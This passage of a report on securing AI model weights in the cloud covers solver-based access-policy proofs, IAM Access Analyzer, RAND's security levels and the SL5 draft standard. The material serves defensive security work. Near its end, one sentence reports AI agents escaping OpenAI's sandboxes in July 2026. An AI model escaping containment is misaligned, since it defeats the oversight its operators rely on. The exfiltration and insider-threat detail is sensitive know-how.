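Suppose the lab's organization has the ID `o-lab`. AWS attaches an organization ID, $o$, to a request if the requester's account belongs to an organization. Let $e$ be true when the request has such an ID. A request breaks the lab's rule if it satisfies

$$V = (a = \text{GetObject}) \land (r \text{ starts with "weights/"}) \land \neg(e \land o = \text{"o-lab"})$$

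GetObject is AWS's name for reading a file. $V$ is the $\neg B$ of the general method.

An engineer who wants to get a stalled job running again writes a bucket policy that lets the principal `*`, meaning anyone, read everything in the bucket:

$$P_1 = (a = \text{GetObject}) \land (r \text{ starts with "weights/"})$$

The formula doesn't mention $p$ because the wildcard matches every principal. The solver looks for a request that satisfies $P_1 \land V$ and finds, for example:

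```
principal:     999/stranger
action:        GetObject
resource:      weights/checkpoint-07
organization:  o-other
```

The stranger controls account 999, so can easily supply the permission that AWS requires on that side.

The engineer then adds a condition that the organization ID must equal `o-lab`:

$$P_2 = P_1 \land e \land (o = \text{"o-lab"})$$

For a request to satisfy $P_2 \land V$, the statement $e \land (o = \text{"o-lab"})$ would have to be both true and false. The formula therefore has no solution, and this bucket policy can't let an outsider read a checkpoint.

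The repair would have left the bucket open if it had mistakenly used AWS's variant of the condition that applies only when the request contains an organization ID. With that variant, $e \land (o = \text{"o-lab"})$ becomes $e \Rightarrow (o = \text{"o-lab"})$, which is true whenever $e$ is false. The solver would return a request from an account that belongs to no organization. Backes and colleagues give a similar example, in which a condition that seems to limit a message queue to one sender lets anyone write to it.

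Even the correct repair doesn't keep out the lab's own researchers, so the lab also needs to prove that nobody outside a short list of roles can read the checkpoints.

### From a thousand solver calls to a billion

Wildcards make these questions very hard in the worst case, and no known method answers all of them quickly. Ordinary policies are much easier. Backes and colleagues measured one million randomly chosen questions, and Zelkova answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. If they all run out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't handle, it returns "unknown", which the lab should treat as a failed check.

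Within five years, AWS went from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion. At that scale, even rare delays caused trouble. If Zelkova can't determine in time whether a bucket is public, AWS treats it as public, which can lock out legitimate users even though nobody has changed the policy. A newer version of one solver timed out on some queries that the old version could solve, so AWS kept both. *CloudSec* (2023), a paper on an open-source policy checker, also reports sudden slowdowns with two leading solvers.

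Most customers also didn't want to write formal rules, so AWS switched from checking whether a policy is correct to reporting who has access. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the method. The software collects the accounts, networks and organizations named in a policy, uses them to build descriptions of who has access, and tests those descriptions with Zelkova, starting with broad ones. For the repaired bucket policy, it would report that members of organization `o-lab` can read the bucket, and a person would then decide whether that is acceptable.

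### What IAM Access Analyzer checks

Customers get these reports through IAM Access Analyzer. AWS divides the tool's findings into external, internal and unused access. Unused-access findings come from activity records and help with cleaning up old permissions, but they aren't proofs.

For external access, the customer chooses a zone of trust, either one account or the whole organization, and the analyzer reports grants to anyone outside it. The lab will therefore see a grant from the weights account to the research account only if it chooses the weights account, rather than the whole organization, as the zone. Findings usually appear within about 30 minutes, but a change to a resource control policy can take up to 24 hours to show up. External analysis is free, so an analyzer limited to the weights account is probably the cheapest useful alarm the lab can set up.

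In June 2025 AWS (2025) added internal analysis, which finds the users and roles inside an organization that can access chosen resources. It evaluates bucket policies, the principals' own policies, permissions boundaries and organization policies together, and repeats the analysis daily. It has several limits that matter to the lab:

- It monitors whole buckets, so the lab needs a separate bucket for its six most capable checkpoints if it wants a separate report on them.
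- It doesn't cover encryption keys or the trust policies of roles. External analysis covers both.
- It doesn't work in organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles. The lab has only 120 researchers, but if it created a new role for each of 200 jobs a day and never deleted any, it would pass the limit within a year.

The analyzer also can't evaluate a key whose policy it isn't allowed to read. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access*, a key policy that gives access to only one administrator role produces an "access denied" error instead of a result. The lab has to let the analyzer read the policy, which doesn't require permission to decrypt anything.

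The lab can also check a policy before deploying it. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists three checks, which test whether a new version of a policy grants more access than the old one, whether a policy grants specified access, and whether it makes a resource public. AWS (2024) introduced the public access check and extended the checks to cover access to critical resources. According to AWS, a "pass" means that the policy rules out the access in question, while a "fail" means only that it might allow some of it. In one AWS example, a new version fails because it grants the same actions as before but omits a condition.

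If the lab's pipeline had run these checks on every change, the engineer's wildcard policy would never have reached the bucket. The lab can also submit its own rule $B$ in place of the old version, and the check will fail any policy that allows more than $B$ does.

### Why separate proofs don't add up

Suppose the weights bucket's policy names the whole research account, `111`, and the policy on a researcher's role allows her to read the bucket. AWS grants her access. But if the lab uses Zelkova to check whether the bucket policy alone allows `111/researcher`, the result is no, because the policy names only `111`. A tool that required each policy to allow access on its own would wrongly conclude that she has none.

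Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, built a tool on top of Zelkova that avoids this error. For this case, leaving aside denials, its formula is

$$\text{allowed} = I(\text{role}) \land \big(R(\text{role}) \lor R(\text{account})\big)$$

where $I$ is the policy on the role and $R$ is the policy on the bucket. The second half is true if the bucket policy allows either the role itself or its account.

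AWS compared its model with the software that actually allows or denies AWS requests, using about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the two agreed every time. The tests also exposed two cases that AWS's documentation described incompletely. They covered how policies combine, but relied on earlier testing of Zelkova for the meaning of each single policy. AWS was also testing its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because the decision software is closed.

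In a second comparison, the new tool gave the same results as an older, hand-built combination of Zelkova checks on all 3,819 requests from an Amazon security tool. The new tool took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. Across one million requests from several services, 99% took less than 349 milliseconds.

Amazon also uses the tool to test changes to service control policies before they take effect. The tests check that a change doesn't allow forbidden access or block access that programs need. Checking for blocked access would be valuable to a lab because a mistaken denial could stop a training run on thousands of accelerators.

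Companies smaller than Amazon can build something similar. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a system for proving that staff at Stedi, a software company, can't reach customer data. The lab's rule about researchers' access to weights has the same form.

### Google Cloud and Azure mostly list access

Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer lists which principals have access to a resource, based on allow policies. According to Google Cloud, it can answer questions such as who can open a bucket at 7 p.m., whereas a solver can cover every hour of the day at once. Since allow policies only add access, a complete list is still good evidence. But the list may include principals whom a deny policy blocks, and it can miss those with indirect access.

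Indirect access is the bigger concern for the lab. In Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the option to follow service-account impersonation is off by default, so a researcher who can impersonate the evaluation program's service account may not appear among the bucket's readers. An older copy of Google's API reference hosted by Debian calls the option "very expensive" because it runs many extra queries, but the lab should still turn it on, at least for the weights project.

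Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that replays access attempts from the past 90 days under a proposed policy and reports what would change. The command-line version uses only the most recent 1,000 log entries, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*. Replaying past attempts is a good way to check whether a change would lock out a training job. But a policy that opened the weights to everyone could produce no warning if no outsider had tried to read them in the past 90 days.

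Azure can list the role assignments that apply to a subscription or storage account, but its roles can contain wildcards, so a role's name doesn't reveal everything its holder may do. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that Azure has received little dedicated study compared with AWS. The open-source tool QUACKY measures how permissive AWS and Azure policies are.

| Tool | What it provides |
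|---|---|
| AWS external and internal access analysis | Proofs for the resource types it supports |
| AWS checks before deployment | Proofs about a proposed policy |
| Google Cloud Policy Analyzer | A list of principals with access |
| Google Cloud Policy Simulator | A test on past requests |
| Azure role assignments | A list of roles and their holders |
| QUACKY, for AWS and Azure | A solver-based measure of how much a policy allows |

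### Ruling out routes with several steps

In the earlier chain of three grants, a solver could correctly prove that no researcher's role can read the weights bucket, even though every researcher could reach it through a build job. A solver can check a single direct link in the lab's map of permissions, but finding an indirect route like this one requires searching the map.

The search also has to account for changes an attacker makes along the way, such as attaching a new policy to a role. Model checkers, programs that explore what becomes possible after each change, can find routes of up to five steps in AWS accounts with hundreds of resources in under a minute. If the search finds nothing, there may still be longer routes, or short ones that use a kind of step the program doesn't model.

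The lab can rule out routes of any length by working from a list $T$ of all the principals it trusts to reach the weights. It then has to prove two things about everyone else:

1. They can't read a checkpoint directly.
2. They can't take any single step that gives them the power of someone on the list, such as assuming a listed role or editing a policy that protects the weights.

Any indirect route from an unlisted principal to a checkpoint must include a step from an unlisted principal to a listed one. If no such step exists, there is no indirect route, and in the earlier blast-radius notation, $R(p)$ is empty for every $p$ outside $T$.

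This approach would have caught the build-job problem. The deployment role is on the list, and the build job's role, which isn't, can reach it in one step. The lab doesn't need to know that researchers can start builds. The proof still depends on including every kind of step that matters, but the number of checks no longer grows with the number of possible routes.

### Five rules to check continuously

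The rules below follow from this approach. The choice of AWS tools is an inference from what each tool covers. "Unlisted" means not on the lab's list of trusted principals.

| Rule | How to check it on AWS |
|---|---|
| No unlisted principal can read a weights bucket | Internal analysis, plus external analysis with the weights account as the zone of trust |
| No unlisted principal can decrypt with a checkpoint key | External analysis of the keys account, plus a new-access check on every change to a key policy |
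| No unlisted principal can assume a listed role or attach it to a machine or job | External analysis of trust policies, plus a search of the permission map |
| No unlisted principal can change the policies or replication rules that protect the weights | A check of each unlisted role's policy for those actions |
| No job that reads weights can write outside its approved buckets | A comparison of the job role's policy with a rule that names those buckets |

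The last rule is needed because an evaluation job could read a checkpoint and save a copy in a research bucket without breaking any of the other four. This is an information flow problem, meaning it concerns where data can go after someone has legitimately read it. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) addresses the same problem for internet-connected devices and reports no earlier paper that verified information flow in their cloud policies. The rule covers only copies to storage, so the lab still needs its egress limit for everything else.

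The lab should run the checks before every policy change and also daily, because an administrator can edit a policy outside the pipeline. Changes to the list of trusted principals need the same two-person approval as changes to the broker's destinations, because all five rules would still pass if an attacker added a compromised role to it.

On Google Cloud, the lab can compare Policy Analyzer's daily list, with impersonation included, against its own list. On Azure, it can make the same comparison using role assignments and the permissions in each role. Either comparison would catch an ordinary mistake, such as a broad role on a folder or management group, but neither is a proof of isolation.

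### What a proof leaves out

An attacker using stolen credentials in a custodian's session, like the intruder who copied LastPass's backups, makes requests that the policies correctly allow.

These tools also don't cover permissions inside a cluster or application. If a scheduler runs all three teams' jobs under one AWS role, Access Analyzer reports one approved reader, whichever researcher submitted the job. The lab has to check the scheduler's rules separately, which is easier if it writes them in a language designed for such analysis. *Cedar* (2024) presents one such language, which AWS uses in its own products and has released as open source.

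The lab can also choose the wrong rule to check. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS considers a policy public if it grants access beyond a limited set of trusted entities named in it. A bucket policy that grants access only to one stranger's named account therefore passes the check for public access. Access Analyzer's external findings also leave out AWS's own services, so they wouldn't reveal a bucket policy that lets an AWS service act for any customer.

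Finally, the proofs assume that the provider's software works as described, which wasn't true of Entra before Microsoft fixed the 2025 flaw. Testers have also found at least one bug that could make a leading solver give a wrong answer. Policy checks can't find flaws like the ones that AI agents used to escape OpenAI's sandboxes in July 2026, so the lab also has to attack its own running systems.

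## Which RAND security levels account isolation can meet

How hard the lab should attack its own systems depends on which attackers it wants to keep out, and RAND's five security levels are a common way to specify those attackers. On an ordinary public cloud, the fictional lab's account design can probably meet the SL2 measures for storing and accessing weights, and many of the SL3 ones. Adding accounts won't get the lab to SL4, because at that level RAND no longer trusts software barriers.

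### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 methods of stealing weights. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined each security level by the class that a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
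| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
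| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND report, still used these definitions.

Insiders start to matter at SL3. RAND's experts estimated that a lone professional would have at most a 20% chance of bribing someone to get closer to an average tech company's weights, and that the most capable SL3 attackers would have a 60% to 80% chance.

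RAND sorts the 38 attack methods into nine categories. Account design mainly affects two of them, which together contain seven methods. These are the misuse of credentials and ways around the access system, such as a wrong setting or a forgotten copy. Separate accounts also limit what an intruder gains by running malicious code or bribing an employee, but they do almost nothing against burglary, tampered chips or signals that leak from hardware. RAND warns that strong defenses in one category don't make up for gaps in another, so even a perfect account design can't reach a security level by itself.

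### The lab's choices at each level

The table combines RAND's measures for storage, copies, access and keys with choices for the fictional lab. Text in italics is inferred, and the rest comes from RAND. RAND doesn't say how many accounts a lab needs. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Choice | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | *One can be enough* | *A separate weights account* | *The full account tree* | *The full tree, as a backup to physical barriers* | *Separate networks in place of accounts* |
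| Storage | Mostly standard cloud | Servers only, no laptops | A few central locations, on machines that no other organization uses | Physically separate setups, in at least a room of their own | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that can't output weights |
| Raw access | Relevant groups of staff | Relevant staff, with every use logged | At most 50 people, on an isolated network | *The same 50 at most*, and never third parties | Nobody works alone |
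| Keys | Encryption, as far as practical | A key management system | *A separate key account*, on machines that no other organization uses | Keys that never leave protected hardware | No way to recover a lost key |
| Identity | Single sign-on with a second factor | Hardware security keys | *A second directory*, with no permanent access | *A second directory*, on locked-down devices | *A directory inside the isolated network* |
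| Transfers | Encryption on untrusted networks | Regular searches for stray copies, or a block on making them | Several approvers per copy, including an executive; *a broker* | Purpose-built hardware with a cap on output | Reviewed physical media, at most 50 GB a month |
| Verification | Yearly internal review | Outside penetration test | Elite outside testers with staff credentials; *policy proofs* | Continual attempts to smuggle weights out | Formal proofs about key hardware |

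The largest change in daily work comes at SL3, where even authorized staff can't simply open a checkpoint. RAND suggests three ways for them to work with the weights:

- They call functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes text and returns text.
- They run any code they like on a machine that releases very little data, for example less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At most 100 people have this access.
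- They use the weights freely on an isolated network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. At most 50 people have this access.

At most 20 people may make full copies of the weights. The lab's ten custodians fit within that limit, and its researchers already work through an interface. The evaluation account is a problem because engineers use it to study the models' internals. RAND notes that popular interpretability and debugging software doesn't fit any of the three arrangements, because it gives the user full access to the weights.

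The lab could keep that software and cap the account's output, but the current limit of 1 GB a day is much too high. For a 2 TB checkpoint, a limit of 1% a year allows 20 GB, which the account could send out in 20 days. RAND also advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its files, which reduces the yearly allowance to at most 2 GB, or two days of output.

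RAND's numbers are examples, though, and they aren't very consistent. It also suggests giving up to 50 researchers an allowance of 1 GB a month each, or up to 600 GB a year, which is 30% of the lab's checkpoint. The SL5 allowance of 50 GB a month comes to the same total, although several people have to review each of those transfers. Some of the experts considered output limits incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

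### Where ordinary cloud accounts stop being enough

For SL3, RAND wants any cloud network that holds weights to be dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud rather than standard AWS. It also rules out machines shared with other organizations. Read literally, that rule excludes an ordinary S3 bucket, because cloud storage services normally keep many customers' files on the same machines.

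The lab has a reasonable substitute on standard AWS. It can encrypt checkpoints before uploading them, keep the master key in a leased hardware security module, and rent whole machines for training and inference. The shared storage then never holds readable weights. RAND accepts that an organization may achieve a level's goals in a slightly different way, and this substitute seems to qualify.

Selling a model through a cloud provider's platform makes SL3 harder to meet. Under RAND's benchmark, no third-party service can have access to the weights, but a provider that sells the lab's model may hold the weights in its own accounts. The three models that the lab sells this way probably miss SL3 for this reason, while the 27 unreleased checkpoints can still meet it.

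SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which must hold even if an attacker completely defeats the other. Different people control the lab's bucket policy and key policy, but AWS's access system enforces both, so a flaw like the one in Microsoft's Entra in 2025 could defeat them together. Against that kind of failure, the whole account tree is one layer, however many accounts it has. A key server that the lab runs itself, and that releases keys only to approved machines, would be a better second layer for stored checkpoints.

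At SL4, RAND wants four independent layers of security and no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. An account boundary is software running on another company's general-purpose hardware, so it can't be the main barrier between a state agency and the weights. RAND suspected that standard cloud service couldn't meet SL4, though a "more boutique service" might. The provider would at least have to put the lab's machines in a separate room. The lab could keep using accounts there, since they would still stop ordinary mistakes and limit what most of its staff can access.

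Serving customers may be impossible at SL4 under RAND's example limit, which allows data equal to 5% of the weights' size to leave the protected setup each year. For the lab's 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, but the lab's customers receive 50 GB of answers a day. The lab would reach the limit in two days, or in about a month if it compressed the answers as far as it can without changing them. RAND says the right threshold needs more research. A higher one might let the lab serve customers, but it would also let a thief steal more of the weights.

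### The draft standard for SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include decision-makers at AI labs, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first draft of the task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

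The draft starts with an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using models. The network can span several sites, and staff can do research on it. It contains smaller isolated networks, called "weight enclaves," for everything that needs direct access to weights. Each enclave has to fit in one building. Physical hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so the limit holds even if an intruder controls every computer inside. People carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives.

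For the fictional lab, this means moving the weights, training, evaluation and inference accounts into an enclave. Research would stay outside the enclave but within the air-gapped network. Only tested and signed code may run inside the enclave, and interactive coding, including notebooks, is forbidden. The design excludes the customer API because the public cannot reach anything on the network, so the lab would have to sell other models, under weaker protection.

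Thiergart and colleagues are considering a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a lab to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it.

Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements for accelerators that can shut out their host computer and resist physical attack. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends on the host's processor, and commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks. Labs can't add these features later, so they would have to persuade chipmakers to include them years in advance.

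The authors left several large questions open:

- They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.
- They are unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand a top state agency, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. If none can, training one model across several sites may be impractical.
- They have no reliable way to detect data that someone has designed to corrupt a model.
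- They haven't set the bandwidth cap, or decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft on June 4 but kept the version number at 0.1. That month, the task force's *Open Questions* page still listed staff vetting, data screening and connections between enclaves.

### The labs' own targets

Anthropic defines its ASL-3 security standard by the attackers it should stop. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 covered criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, along with a handful of other groups with state-level resources. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of an earlier version, describes the standard more simply as protection against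 theft by non-state adversaries.

ASL-3 is close to SL3 for outsiders. It is weaker for insiders because Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from it that same month. RAND's definition of SL3 covers them, with a senior member of the research team as an example. A lab that did only what ASL-3 requires would therefore fall short of SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, still sets ASL-3 as the company's minimum.

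The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5, one level higher, for roughly that last kind of model. Both SL4 and SL5 rule out ordinary cloud accounts as a customer's main defense.

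OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework includes multi-party approval, which is also in RAND's SL3 benchmark, but outsiders can't tell from a list of measures which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

Estimates of the levels labs have reached are opinions, and they go out of date quickly. In 2024, many of RAND's experts believed that many organizations already had a lot of the listed measures, especially the lower-level ones. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might" already be using the basic measures for protecting research know-how. Neither estimate is based on an audit. If some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware, as mentioned in the FAR.AI talk, they may not even meet SL2's rule that weights stay on servers.

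### Meeting the measures without reaching the level

RAND defines each security level by which attackers a lab can likely stop, and says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A lab could adopt every measure in the table and still lose its weights to the attackers it planned for. If it treats the benchmarks as a checklist, for example, it may buy the right products but set them up badly.

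This is a good reason not to certify a lab from the table, which is more useful for finding weaknesses. A lab with no inventory of its copies, for example, almost certainly isn't at SL2, however good its other measures are. A lab that misses a measure should have to explain what it does instead, as with encrypted checkpoints on shared storage.

To learn whether the isolation would stop an attacker, the lab has to have someone attack it. It could put a dummy checkpoint in the weights account, give outside testers a researcher's credentials, and see how far they get in a few months with a budget similar to a crime syndicate's. If they fail, that is better evidence for SL3 than a completed table of controls, though another team might still succeed.

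Even a system that really is at a given level can fail against repeated attacks. Suppose it stops 95% of standard operations by state agencies, and ten such operations target the lab over several years. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year, against all their targets together.

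The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2, and mostly about SL3. They disagreed about the highest levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The table's right-hand columns are therefore much less certain than its left-hand ones.

### Research know-how

The account tree also leaves many of the lab's techniques and design choices unprotected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "algorithmic insights" and cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A rival with plenty of chips might prefer the lab's methods to the lab's current model, since the methods would also help with the next one.

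All 120 researchers at the fictional lab work in one research account, outside the protected part of the tree. A thief who hijacks one researcher's access can't open a checkpoint, but may be able to read all three teams' training code. An egress limit doesn't prevent this, because 1 GB a day is enough for 100,000 documents of 10 kilobytes each.

Separate accounts can still provide part of the protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing know-how into compartments, with stricter separation at each level. At the third level, the access system keeps people out of other teams' compartments. At the fourth, each compartment has its own encryption keys. At the fifth, a lab may use different cloud accounts or suppliers for its most sensitive compartments, so that one compromised supplier is less likely to expose them all.

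The lab could begin by splitting its research account into three accounts, one for each model family. This would cost much less than splitting the training and inference accounts, because code repositories don't need thousands of accelerators. Researchers would miss some useful ideas from other teams and would have to ask for a summary when they needed one.

Account isolation cannot stop someone from describing a training method in conversation or taking it to a new job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to acquire know-how, and their experts worried most about those that work through people. They advise labs to protect weights first and then add measures for know-how, in part because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A lab may reasonably choose different security levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.
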